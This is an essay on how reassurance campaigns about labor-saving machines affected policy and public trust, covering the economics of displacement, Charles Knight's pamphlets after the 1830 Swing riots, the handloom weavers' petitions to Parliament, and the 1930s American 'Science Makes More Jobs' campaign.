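# How reassurance campaigns about automation shaped policy and public trust

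## What automation reassurances claim, and how they can be tested

Since the early nineteenth century, employers, politicians, economists and some trade unions have told workers that they would not lose their livelihoods to new machines. The message has appeared in pamphlets, speeches and newspaper articles, and most recently in public statements by companies that sell artificial intelligence. How often it is true and what effects it has are separate questions, because its accuracy does not determine whether people believe it. For example, a false reassurance can persuade a government that displaced workers need no help.

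A *reassurance campaign* is an organized effort to persuade workers or the public that a labor-saving technology will not harm employment. One economist's opinion is not a campaign, but campaigns borrow from economists, whose views sometimes change. David Ricardo, a founder of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later, he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suggest that the distress of cotton workers probably influenced him.

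*Technological unemployment* is unemployment caused by machines replacing labor faster than new work appears. John Maynard Keynes gave the term its classic definition in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), and in the next paragraph called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". *Displacement* is the loss of a particular job or task to a machine, whatever happens to total employment. A great deal of displacement can occur with little lasting technological unemployment. Autor (2015) notes in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that agriculture's share of the American workforce fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000, mostly because of machinery and other new technology, while the unemployment rate showed no apparent long-run rise.

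An *aggregate claim* is about total employment or average wages, not what happens to particular workers. The management writer Peter Drucker made one in the 1960s when he said that automation eliminates jobs in some plants and industries, but "its over-all effect is to create more jobs than it destroys" (reprinted in the newsletter Pessimists Archive). That can be true even if everyone in a given plant is out of work, but a worker there may well hear it as a promise about their own job.

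### Three routes by which work comes back

Economists describe three ways an economy can replace jobs lost to machines. Lower prices raise sales of the product itself, higher real incomes raise spending on other things, and new tasks appear that need people.

The first route depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly sales rise when a price falls. Suppose a trade employs 100 people and labor is its only cost. A machine doubles output per worker, and competition forces employers to pass the whole saving on to customers, which halves the price. If the elasticity is constant at e, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^e. Since each worker now produces twice as much, employment becomes 100 × 2^e ÷ 2, or 100 × 2^(e−1).

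| Elasticity (e) | Sales (100 before the machine) | Workers (100 before the machine) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 |

The same machine can remove 29 jobs or add 41, depending on the price elasticity of demand, not on the machine's engineering. Competition also matters, because if the owners keep the price unchanged, sales stay the same and 50 people lose their jobs, whatever the elasticity.

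Elasticities also change over time. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, estimated them for three American industries. The figure fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. In the earlier example, the 100 workers would become 219 with the 1810 cotton figure and 51 with the 1995 one. Bessen's explanation is that when cloth is expensive, most people go without it for most purposes, so a price cut brings in many new buyers and uses. Once nearly everyone has enough, a further cut brings in few. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. By contrast, production jobs in broadwoven textiles fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for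 some of that loss, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. A mill owner's promise that machines would bring more work into the trade would therefore have held for generations if made in 1820, but would have been badly wrong in 1958.

Where the first route fails, the second may still work. When e is 0.5, customers buy 41 percent more at half the price, so they spend 71 instead of 100. The 29 they save equals the wages of the 29 workers the trade has let go. If customers spend it on other goods, made by labor alone at the same wage, it pays for 29 jobs elsewhere. When e is 1.5, the trade gains 41 workers, but its customers' extra spending comes out of other trades, which lose 41. In this simplified economy, total spending determines the number of jobs, and elasticity determines how they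 are divided among trades.

Economists have long argued that the amount of work to go round is not fixed. In 1891 David Schloss named the contrary belief the "theory of the Lump of Labour". Autor gives the example of the car, which ruined the horse trades in the 1920s but led to roadside motels and fast food. People also don't seem to run out of things to buy. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but most people evidently preferred to work longer and have more.

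However, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that demand for labor keeps pace with productivity only if workers' share of national income stays constant. That share was roughly constant for much of the twentieth century, but in the United States it has fallen by about six percentage points since the early 2000s. The savings in the example bring back 29 jobs only if people, rather than machines, make whatever customers buy next.

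*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (the "displacement effect"). It also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do (the "productivity effect"). New tasks in which people have the advantage bring labor back in (the "reinstatement effect"). The second and third effects don't necessarily outweigh the first. Workers fare worst when a machine is only slightly better than the cheap labor it replaces, because it displaces just as many people but generates little extra demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo call it simply wrong to presume that every technology raises total demand for labor because it raises productivity. They estimate that in the United States, displacement was stronger and reinstatement considerably weaker in the three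 decades before they wrote than in earlier decades.

New tasks have nonetheless been plentiful. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions of the index that US Census staff use to classify the job titles people write on their forms. They estimate that roughly 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940, such as fingernail technician and solar photovoltaic electrician. The figure is approximate because the Census Bureau does not count how many people hold each title, so the economists assumed that employment within an occupation divides in proportion to its numbers of old and new titles. In their later paper, they used workers' own written answers instead. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, that paper found that 18 percent of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. The shorter window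 must explain part of the difference, but it is hard to say how much.

For reassurances about automation, the cause of new work matters more than its exact share. The 2024 study sorted a century of patents by whether they resembled the tasks workers perform (automation) or the things an occupation produces (augmentation). Augmentation patents led to new job titles and growth in the occupations concerned, while automation patents produced no new titles and reduced employment. Other inventions may therefore have created the new jobs that people credit to a labor-saving machine of the same era.

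### Four tests of accuracy

Total employment is the easiest measure to check, and the easiest test for a reassurance to pass. The claim that automation won't reduce overall employment holds if the share of the population in work doesn't fall after a machine is introduced. But wars, booms and the entry of women into paid work also change that share, so a good result shows that the economy absorbed the machine, but not whether the machine helped. A decade of falling employment is equally weak evidence against the claim, since a slump in spending destroys jobs even without new technology.

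Claims about *incumbent workers*, the people already in an occupation when the machine arrives, need a separate test. In Autor's example, a builder who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally see his wages fall as excavators spread, even if construction booms. To test such claims properly, researchers have to follow individuals from one job to the next, which few historical sources allow. Evidence on new work gives some reason for pessimism about displaced workers, especially older ones. The 2026 study by Autor and colleagues finds that new work goes disproportionately to younger and better-educated people, even within the same narrow occupation and industry.

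Wages and job quality also have to be checked, because someone who loses skilled work and takes a worse job still counts as employed. Total employment in British cotton rose between 1806 and 1820 while, by Acemoglu and Johnson's account, the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved. Job quality includes working conditions. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) conclude in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* that the problem with the early factories was "the low quality of work in the mills", not a shortage of work.

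The last test is how long recovery takes. Keynes's "temporary" specifies no length of time, and neither do most similar promises. Mokyr and colleagues report that, by many estimates, wages in the Industrial Revolution took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the rise in productivity. On those estimates, a worker could have heard an accurate promise of long-run gains at twenty and retired before he benefited from them.

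The same tests apply to alarms about automation. In 1995 the American writer Jeremy Rifkin quoted with approval a union leader's forecast that within thirty years as little as 2 percent of the world's labor force could produce everything people needed. By 2025 that forecast had proved wrong by a very wide margin.

### Three tests of influence

Whether a campaign worked is a separate question, and its effects can be measured in three ways. *Reach* is the number of people who saw or heard the message. Print runs and budgets give some idea of reach, but they record what a sponsor sent out, not what people took in. Measuring *change in opinion* requires data on what people believed before and after the campaign, ideally alongside data from a similar group who never met the message. *Change in policy* is the most consequential effect. Researchers can look for a *foreclosed policy*, meaning a measure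 under serious discussion that lawmakers dropped at least partly because a reassurance made it seem unnecessary.

Influence is much harder to show than accuracy. A historian can check a prediction about jobs against a reasonable record of what happened to jobs, but showing that it influenced anybody also requires knowing what people would have thought, and what a legislature would have done, without it. Timing makes influence even harder to judge. Mokyr and colleagues observe that worry about technology has often surfaced when growth was slowing, which is also when a sponsor has most reason to answer it. When growth returns, the worry fades as it would have done anyway, and the campaign appears to have succeeded.

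A second complication is that a government can refuse to help displaced workers who have little political power, even if no one has persuaded it that they will be fine. Britain made the destruction of machinery punishable by death in 1769, as the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey recalls in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, and before 1832 fewer than one in ten British men could vote. Showing that a reassurance foreclosed a policy therefore requires evidence that it influenced the decision, such as a minister citing it as a reason or a committee shelving its draft after hearing it, and not just evidence that inaction followed.

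### Two readings of the record

Scholars who look back over two centuries of argument about machines tend to settle on one of two readings.

Alarms about total employment have repeatedly been wrong. Mokyr and colleagues judge that predictions of widespread technological unemployment were "by and large, wrong". Early nineteenth-century machines could take over only a limited range of human activities, and they created a need for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Invention also produced entirely new industries, which economists of the day failed to foresee. Autor adds that the share of Americans in paid work rose during the twentieth century, even as productivity multiplied. He thinks journalists and experts dwell on the tasks machines take and overlook how machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. He quotes a US presidential commission, which concluded in 1966 that technology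 "eliminates jobs, not work". But he also writes that no economic principle guarantees that every adult can earn a living.

The second reading focuses on who received the gains, and when. Frey points out that output per worker in Britain grew by 46 percent between 1770 and 1840, while ordinary people's real wages stagnated or, towards the bottom, fell. Acemoglu and Johnson criticize what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that higher productivity eventually raises everyone's wages. They argue that for workers to share in the gains, the technology must create new tasks or enough hiring in related trades, and workers must have enough bargaining power and political voice to claim a share. Early industrial Britain largely lacked both conditions, because new tasks were not widespread until after about 1850 and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively.

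These camps disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Mokyr and colleagues concede the lost working lifetime, and Acemoglu and Johnson accept that living standards have risen enormously since. Some people hold a version of both views. At a congressional briefing described by the American Historical Association (2017), three historians of technology agreed that automation's benefits clearly outweighed its drawbacks, and that workers would need training, portable pensions and access to medical insurance to cope with it.

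The main disagreement is over what ended the bad decades. If new products and new tasks did, patience was sound advice, though hard on the people who received it. But it was bad advice if workers had to win their share through votes and unions, because waiting would not have secured it. British history makes the two explanations hard to separate. New tasks spread after about 1850, and Parliament gave many urban working men the vote in 1867 and trade unions secure legal standing in 1871, so both explanations fit the later rise in wages. The earlier upturn, which Frey dates to the 1840s, fits the first explanation better because it came before most working men could vote.

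## Pamphlets for British workers after the Swing riots, 1830–1845

In late August 1830, farm laborers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. The attacks spread across England under the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, and 514 attacks on threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Before the machines came, hand threshing had supplied up to half of a laborer's winter income.

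The Society for the Diffusion of Useful Knowledge answered the rioters in print. Its members were educators and politicians who wanted to supply the working classes with cheap reading, and its leader was Henry Brougham, a Whig who became Lord Chancellor in November 1830. Its publisher, Charles Knight, had lost all his money in the financial panic of 1825 and recovered with the help of the society's business. He believed in machines, and he also made his living from mechanized printing.

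Knight's *An Address to the Labourers, on the Subject of Destroying Machinery* came out around October 1830. It was an anonymous eight-page pamphlet that cost a penny, or less in bulk, according to History of Information's *Charles Knight Promotes the Advantages of Technology to Agricultural Workers*. The discount suggests Knight expected some buyers to hand copies out. *Lord Brougham, Charles Knight, and The Rights of Industry* (Kennedy, 1962) puts sales at 10,000 in a few days and 120,000 more later, but History of Information does not vouch for those figures and notes that copies are now exceptionally scarce.

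Knight finished *The Results of Machinery*, a 216-page book subtitled *Cheap Production and Increased Employment*, on December 28, 1830. It was anonymous, and people often thought Brougham had written it. Knight later reported sales of 50,000 by 1845. The book cost a shilling, nearly a fifth of a week's earnings for a handloom weaver on five and a half shillings, so many of the people it addressed could hardly have afforded it.

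### Knight's printing example

Knight blamed opposition to machines on "a want of knowledge", and he took his first example from the book in the reader's hands. History of Information's *In Response to the Swing Riots Charles Knight Explains How Mechanized Printing* reprints the passage. He wrote that one printer could do the work of 200 copyists writing by hand, so 199 of them probably lost their trade. But a thousand printed books then sold for each handwritten one, and bookmaking came to employ at least a hundred times as many people as before. Knight wrote that if the copyists could destroy the presses and type in London alone, 20,000 people would lose their work to make room for 200 at most.

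This argument depends on the thousandfold rise in sales. If each printer produced 200 times as much as a copyist, making a thousand times as many books would take five times as many printers as there had been copyists. The rest of the hundredfold gain in jobs must come from papermakers, typefounders, binders and others. Knight gave no figures for these trades, but his total is correct if 200 copyists had kept about 21 such people busy and each book still needed as much of their labor as before. The table below keeps those assumptions and varies only the growth in sales.

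| Book sales (1 before the press) | Printers (replacing 200 copyists) | Papermakers, binders and others (21 before) | All workers (221 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 105 | 110 |
| 40 | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| 200 | 200 | 4,200 | 4,400 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 22,000 |

If sales grow only fivefold, the industry loses half its workers. Sales must grow roughly tenfold to keep the number of jobs level, and more than 200-fold before printers outnumber the old copyists. Book sales grew that much because hardly anyone had owned a book before. Even so, the last two columns make Knight's case look stronger than it was, because papermakers were also getting machines, as he explained in the same chapter.

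Knight's second calculation, about *The Results of Machinery* itself, is less cheerful than he made it sound. A handwritten copy would cost two pounds, 40 times the printed price, so the same money would buy the public 250 copies instead of 10,000. Making the 250 by hand would occupy 250 copyists, while about 20 printers could produce all 10,000 in a week. More than nine-tenths of the work therefore disappears in the job that the machine took over, and the gains go to papermakers, binders and other trades. Knight was now assuming an elasticity of one. If the price had also fallen fortyfold in his story of the copyists, the thousandfold rise in sales would imply an elasticity of about 1.9.

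He was vaguer about timing. His count of London workers came from 1830, which by his reckoning was some 350 years after printing began, but he told readers that the extra demand had come within "a year or two". He wrote that the copyists "had to turn their hands to some other trade" and said no more about them.

Knight then claimed that machines had similar effects in "almost all trades", "sooner or later". His best recent evidence came from engraving. Steel plates, introduced about seven years earlier, could print 20,000 copies, while copper plates could print a thousand at most. Some people had expected steel plates to ruin the engravers, but Knight said there were more engravers than ever, because cheap prints sold to people who could not have afforded them before. However, most households had previously gone without prints, as they had gone without books.

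### Threshing machines and the riots

Grain output, however, could not grow enough to keep every thresher employed. A threshing machine driven by horses raised output per worker about fivefold, and one driven by water about tenfold, so full employment for threshers would have required at least five times as much grain. Cheaper threshing could not make fields yield that much more, and people who have enough bread do not buy five times as much when its price falls. The machines also created no new skilled occupation. Farmers replaced the men who used flails with equipment that horses, women and boys could work.

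Caprettini and Voth tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned the machines, and added those listed in the Board of Agriculture's farm surveys. They then matched the machines to records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of parishes without one.

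That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, or something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. The economists therefore used soil type to isolate the machines' effect, which works if soil affected the riots only through the machines. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, but heavy soil showed no relation to poor relief, population density or unrest before 1830. By this method, each additional recorded machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots in 1830–1832, compared with fewer than 0.4 in an ordinary regression.

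The higher figure probably overstates the effect of a single machine. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements mentioning one, so each recorded machine probably represents several actual machines. The evidence that machines caused riots is much stronger than the estimate of how many riots they caused.

A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots. But unemployment followed the pattern expected if machines were a cause. Where machines had spread, it was about two percentage points higher in winter and no different in summer. Access to other jobs also seems to have mattered. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing center, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. Caprettini and Voth call this result suggestive, because the soil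 method is weaker in the smaller samples. Still, the overall pattern is hard to explain by ignorance, since laborers rioted where machines had taken their winter wages and apparently did so less where they could leave for other work.

### The handloom weavers

Weaving suited Knight's argument better, because people did buy far more cloth as it became cheaper. Recent history also seemed to support him. When machines took over cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century, plentiful cheap yarn created well-paid work at handlooms, which many former spinners took up. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who thought this experience led many economists to expect every later machine to be just as painless.

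Handloom weavers' average weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, the drop behind the collapse in real wages mentioned earlier, and to 75 in 1830. Factory workers in cotton earned about 120 pence a week in both 1806 and 1820. Even so, the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000 between those years. Hansard, the printed record of parliamentary debates, reports that as late as 1834 a speaker said there was more than enough work for every weaver, and that men in constant work still earned only five or six shillings a week.

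The power loom cannot explain all of this fall. Britain had only about 14,150 power looms in 1820. Even if each did the work of four handlooms, a ratio that the weavers' champion John Maxwell gave in 1835, they matched fewer than 57,000 hand weavers. Hand weaving was easy to learn and a handloom was cheap, so newcomers kept entering the trade. The power loom mattered more later. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a hand weaver, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000. The buyers Knight expected did come, but they increasingly bought from factories, which employed mostly women and children.

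Some of those buyers had previously bought from India. The MP John Bowring told the Commons in 1835 that the East India Company had once taken six to eight million pieces of Indian cotton goods a year, and that this trade had almost ceased. He said many weavers in the Dacca district had starved and most of the others had gone into farming. Job counts that cover only Britain do not include these weavers.

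### Ricardo's reversal

Ten years before *The Results of Machinery*, David Ricardo explained how workers who feared machines might be right. He had once reasoned that if machines quadrupled the output of stockings while demand only doubled, employers would use the capital they had saved to hire the dismissed workers for something else. But in his 1821 chapter "On Machinery", in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he gave an example in which the money to hire them no longer exists.

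A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and equipment and £13,000 for wages. Each year his workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half of them to build a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after he takes his usual £2,000, only £5,500 remains for wages, and he must dismiss more than half his workers. From then on, total output can fall from £15,000 to £7,500 a year and still replace his outlay and maintain his profit.

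Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machines often hurt them "is not founded on prejudice and error". He described a related case in which a farmer gains by giving horses the food that had supported fifty men, and the men become surplus. This closely resembles the case of the threshing machine, which horses often drove. Economists still recognized the point in 1830, when Senior allowed in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* that machinery could lower general wages if building it diverted labor from making goods for workers, or if the machine itself consumed more of such goods than it produced. Knight's claim about "almost all trades" made little allowance for either case.

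But Ricardo did not want to discourage machines. He thought that employers adopted them gradually, usually with new savings, and that higher profits would in time pay for more workers. He also thought that if Britain rejected machines, capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home. He could have agreed with Knight that laborers should leave threshing machines alone, but not that they had misunderstood their own interests.

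### Replies from radicals and others

Thomas Hodgskin, Robert Owen and other radical writers for the working classes objected less to machines than to a system in which employers kept most of what the machines produced. The *Poor Man's Guardian*, an illegal penny weekly founded in 1831, published similar arguments for working-class readers. Evidence that printing presses create jobs does not answer this objection, which is about who gets the income. Knight did discuss the relations of capital and labor in a second tract in 1831, and trade unions and strikes in another in 1834.

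The radical publisher William Hone feared machines even more than the socialists did. *William Hone to Robert Southey, 25 November, 1830*, a private letter, called machinery "the Jaggernaut of our country" and predicted that it would crush property and rank along with everything else. Library Ireland's *Machinery in Ireland (and the printing of The Dublin Penny Journal)*, an article from the *Dublin Penny Journal*, was friendlier. It called *The Results of Machinery* "very valuable" and favored the spread of new inventions. But it objected that Knight blamed workers' opposition solely on ignorance, and argued that the opposition came from an instinct for self-preservation.

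### What the weavers asked of Parliament

In the 1830s the weavers petitioned Parliament for local boards of trade to regulate their wages. MPs had given a minimum-wage bill a sympathetic hearing in 1795, according to the economic historian William Cunningham in *The Industrial Revolution*, but opinion then hardened. A committee of 1808 unanimously called a minimum price for cotton work "wholly inadmissible in principle", and a committee of 1811 warned against halting labor-saving improvement. In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration, in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry*, recognized that power looms were gradually but certainly displacing handlooms.

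The petitioners made some progress in 1834 and 1835, when a select committee heard their case at length. The committee named machinery first among five causes of their distress and recommended regulating wages, though only 15 of its 67 members voted for the report. Maxwell then asked the Commons for permission to introduce a bill. The House refused by 129 votes to 41, according to Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*.

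The bill's opponents acknowledged the weavers' distress. Bowring, who had sat on the committee, called their condition "most deplorable" and said it would get worse. He spoke of "temporary suffering" in the transition to machines, but he argued mainly that wage laws fail. He said a starving weaver would accept nine shillings if nobody would hire him at the legal ten, and employers would move to power looms or to other towns, as silk masters had left the London district of Spitalfields when the law fixed wages there. Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade, called the proposal a "delusion". Both Bowring and the radical MP Joseph Hume hoped the weavers would find other occupations.

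Maxwell replied that they had nowhere to go, because farming already had too many workers and unions in other trades kept newcomers out. He was partly right, since the cotton districts offered few alternatives before factory work expanded in the 1820s. By 1835 there were more openings, though seldom for middle-aged men.

Bowring's strong objections to a wage floor did not apply to every kind of help. William Gillon, an ally of Maxwell, pointed out that Parliament had recently voted £20 million to West Indian slave owners when it abolished slavery, and he challenged Thomson to propose the same sum for the weavers. That would have come to £25 for each of the 800,000 people said to live by weaving, or about 21 months' pay for a weaver on five and a half shillings a week. Thomson did not take up the challenge. Bowring himself suggested training in design, tribunals for disputes and published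 tables of current wages.

In July 1837 Maxwell asked for a commission of inquiry and lost by 53 votes to 45. According to Hansard, Thomson feared that it would "excite false expectations and false hopes". The government still appointed a royal commission later that year, with Nassau Senior among its members, and he completed its report in 1841. According to Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, the most that anyone could do for the weavers was to help them leave a decaying trade, and this was more a task for individuals and charities than for the state.

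### The pamphlets' influence and the long run

Knight's pamphlets probably had little to do with these refusals. Parliament had turned against wage regulation 22 years before he wrote, and in 1835 Bowring quoted the reports of 1808 and 1811 at length, while no speaker is on record as mentioning Knight or the society. Belief in machinery did not determine MPs' views on relief either. Hansard records that in March 1834 Edward Baines, MP for Leeds, praised machinery and supported the weavers' petition for boards of trade in the same speech, though he opposed Maxwell's bill the following year. Knight seems to have presented workers with a view of the economy that most of their rulers already held. Cunningham, who thought the weavers' trade was doomed and the state was right to stay out, writes in *The Industrial Revolution* that laissez-faire by then had "such a strong hold" that the weavers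 could expect little support.

The pamphlets probably did not end the riots. Soldiers put them down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Knight based his book *Knowledge is power* on the two tracts of 1831. In the introduction to the 1859 edition, he wrote that the "blind rage" of 1830 had passed and that laborers now found the flail too irksome, and he credited the spread of knowledge. But he also quoted the engineer Joseph Whitworth, who said American workers welcomed machines more readily than British ones, partly because of education and partly because Britain had more workers than well-paid jobs. If both men were right, laborers may have grown less hostile because they understood machines better, because they could find other work, or both.

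Knight was right about much in the long run. Printing created far more work than it destroyed, and cotton employed many more people in 1830 than it had before the spinning machines. Acemoglu and Johnson report wide agreement that real wages across the British economy rose steadily from the mid- or late 1830s, within a few years of his book, although wages in the cotton factories rose little until about 1850.

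## The American campaign that science makes jobs, 1930–1940

American officials worried about displaced workers before the Depression. In 1927, with unemployment at 3.9 percent, Labor Secretary James J. Davis gave a speech on the problem (reprinted at length by the economics blog Conversable Economist). Davis, a former ironworker, described bottle machines that produced 41 times as much per worker as hand glassblowing, and a new sheet-steel mill with six times the capacity of the old process. He said he was "not an alarmist", because new industries had always absorbed displaced workers in the long run, but he thought machines were now arriving faster than new industries. He asked for "a way of caring for this fellow made temporarily jobless" and wanted no limits on machinery.

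The alarm had some basis in the census, which showed fewer factory wage earners in 1923 than in 1919, and fewer still in 1925. A speaker quoted in the congressional hearings *Unemployment in the United States* said in May 1930 that these declines had "conjured up a new spectre, technological unemployment". In the same hearings, the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the country's main union body, reported that factories had more than doubled their output between 1899 and 1919 and taken on nearly 4.4 million more workers. Between 1919 and 1929, by its figures, they raised output by another 42 percent with 585,000 fewer workers. Output per worker had grown by 11 percent in the first twenty years and by 52 percent in the next ten.

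These figures leave out the rest of the economy, and factory employment was unusually high in 1919 because of the postwar boom. The AFL accepted that service jobs were growing but said there were "not nearly enough". In October 1930 President Herbert Hoover asked a committee to look into the question. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Employment Statistics*, published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 1931, found that nobody could tell, except by broad estimate, how many of the workers who left factories and railroads in the 1920s had found jobs elsewhere. The government had no employment series for construction or for many service occupations, so no one in 1930 could verify claims that the displaced workers had all found work or that they had not.

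### Scientists answer their critics

By 1932 millions were out of work and many people blamed machines. Kevles describes this mood in *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's*. William Green, the AFL's president, argued that new industries had hired displaced workers during the 1920s but that there were now none to do so. Hoover's Committee on Recent Social Trends warned of "grave maladjustments" unless "social invention" sped up or mechanical invention slowed down. Howard Scott, the leader of the Technocracy movement, predicted that rising productivity would cause permanent unemployment and perhaps the collapse of capitalism. He wanted technicians to run the economy and price goods by the energy used to make them, and he promised ten times the 1929 standard of living for a 16-hour week. Some clergymen and writers revived a bishop's 1927 proposal for a moratorium on scientific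 research.

It is hard to know how many people wanted a moratorium. Weiner, in *Physics in the Great Depression*, notes that its supporters spoke up only occasionally, but that leading scientists saw it as a serious threat because they needed public money. Congress had cut federal research funds by 12.5 percent for 1932–33. The scientists defending their work against the charge that it destroyed jobs also faced layoffs in their own field. By 1933, according to Kevles, General Electric had dismissed about half of its laboratory staff and AT&T almost 40 percent.

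Frank Jewett, who ran AT&T's Bell Laboratories, made an early reply in mid-1932, when he dedicated the Hall of Science for the coming Chicago world's fair. He complained of "a senseless fear of science" and of calls for laws to halt the spread of existing technology. The American Institute of Physics, a new federation of physics societies, organized a larger effort with the New York Electrical Society, a group of engineers. On February 22, 1934, they held an all-day symposium in New York called "Science Makes More Jobs". The speakers included Jewett, the Nobel laureate Robert Millikan, General Electric's research director William Coolidge, and Karl Compton, who was president of MIT and chairman of the institute's board. Radio stations carried the talks nationwide, and the organizers read out letters from President Franklin Roosevelt and Albert Einstein. Einstein's letter, as Weiner quotes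 it, warned that cuts do lasting damage to research, which is a different argument from the symposium's claim that science creates jobs.

The *New York Times* reported the event on its front page, under a headline saying that leaders denied science cut jobs. A line below the headline gave Millikan's view that technological unemployment was a myth, along with Compton's proposal for federal subsidies for invention. In an editorial the next day, the *Times* wrote that neither the statistics nor the argument was new, that the scientists seemed "as helpless as the economists", and that nobody had found a way to absorb new techniques with the least distress. "The question of pace is all important," it added, much as Davis had said seven years earlier.

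The scientists gained little in the short run. The Science Advisory Board, which Roosevelt appointed in 1933 and Compton chaired, closed in 1935, and everyone involved called it a failure. Research money and jobs for physicists returned gradually after 1935 as the economy recovered. Physics Today's *Physics in the Great Depression* (2015) concludes that the public was unconvinced and that the physicists had oversold their economic case. That may be right, but national opinion polling began only in 1935, so there is no measure of what listeners thought before and after the broadcast.

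### The fairs and the manufacturers

In *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?*, the main history of this debate, Bix (2000) devotes separate chapters to how business and scientists defended machines, but the two efforts overlapped. Bix describes company leaders working with prominent scientists and engineers on a public relations campaign that used advertisements, speeches, articles and exhibits at world's fairs.

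The fairs had by far the largest audiences. MIT Technology Review's *Technology as Hope* (2005) reports that Chicago's Century of Progress, which opened in 1933, and the New York fair of 1939 together attracted more than 90 million visitors, although admission cost 50 and 75 cents. Jewett led the scientists who helped plan the Chicago fair, and they saw it as a chance to improve technology's image. About 400 scientists and businessmen advised on the exhibits. Visitors could watch a working car assembly line, and a statue outside the Hall of Science showed a robot pushing a man and a woman forward. The official guidebook had the slogan "Science Finds—Industry Applies—Man Conforms", which probably did little to reassure people who had lost their jobs.

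Companies spent millions of dollars on exhibits at the two fairs. In New York, Westinghouse showed a seven-foot robot that smoked cigarettes, and General Motors showed Futurama, a huge model of an American city in 1960 with seven-lane highways. Almost 27 million people saw Futurama. The historian Robert Rydell told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for it helped push the government to build a national highway system in the 1950s. If he is right, the fair's clearest effect on policy was on roads. Many visitors came to be entertained, and attendance figures measure only the fairs' reach.

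The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), the main lobby for American industry, took up public relations shortly after the scientists' first replies. Tedlow (1976), in *The National Association of Manufacturers and Public Relations during the New Deal*, traces the move to September 1933, when a group of industrialists who had taken over the failing association in 1931 decided that business needed a public voice. In 1937 alone, the NAM received more than $3.25 million worth of free billboard, newspaper and radio advertising. According to Hagley Library's *The National Association of Manufacturers and Visual Propaganda* (2014), its publicity arm distributed 11 million employee leaflets and put up 45,000 billboards, which an estimated 65 million Americans passed each day.

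Those figures can't be added to the audience for the message about machines, because the NAM was selling free enterprise in general and attacking the New Deal and the unions. No one seems to have counted how much of the material dealt with technology. The campaign's results were also disappointing on its own terms. Roosevelt won reelection by a landslide in 1936, and according to a 1944 internal report, the association's rhetoric about freedom and slavery made "few converts" among people in the middle. Business leaders often blamed their unpopularity on the public's poor grasp of economics, much as Knight had blamed the Swing riots on ignorance. Tedlow remarks that this diagnosis lets businessmen avoid changing anything they do.

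### Compton's essay of 1938

When Compton returned to the subject in 1938, his argument was more careful than the symposium's title. He separated "industry as a whole" from particular people and places (*In a 1938 article, MIT's president argued that technical progress didn't mean fewer jobs*, 2024). For industry as a whole, he wrote, "technological unemployment is a myth", because technology had created many new industries and had lowered costs enough to bring goods "within reach of large masses of purchasers". But he accepted that such unemployment "may be a very serious social problem" in a town whose mill had closed or a craft that a new method had replaced.

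Compton's second reason is the price mechanism in Knight's story of the copyists, but not every company cut its prices. AT&T was replacing operators with dial equipment in the early 1930s, and Kevles reports that it didn't lower its rates and kept paying its usual $9 dividend while prices fell across the economy. A lower price doesn't always help, either. *Fortune* magazine brought together executives, bankers, economists, labor leaders and a senator, and published their conclusions as *How can the U.S. achieve full employment?* (1939). The group wanted industry to pass on more of its savings in lower prices and higher wages, but doubted that people would use many more matches if matches were cheaper.

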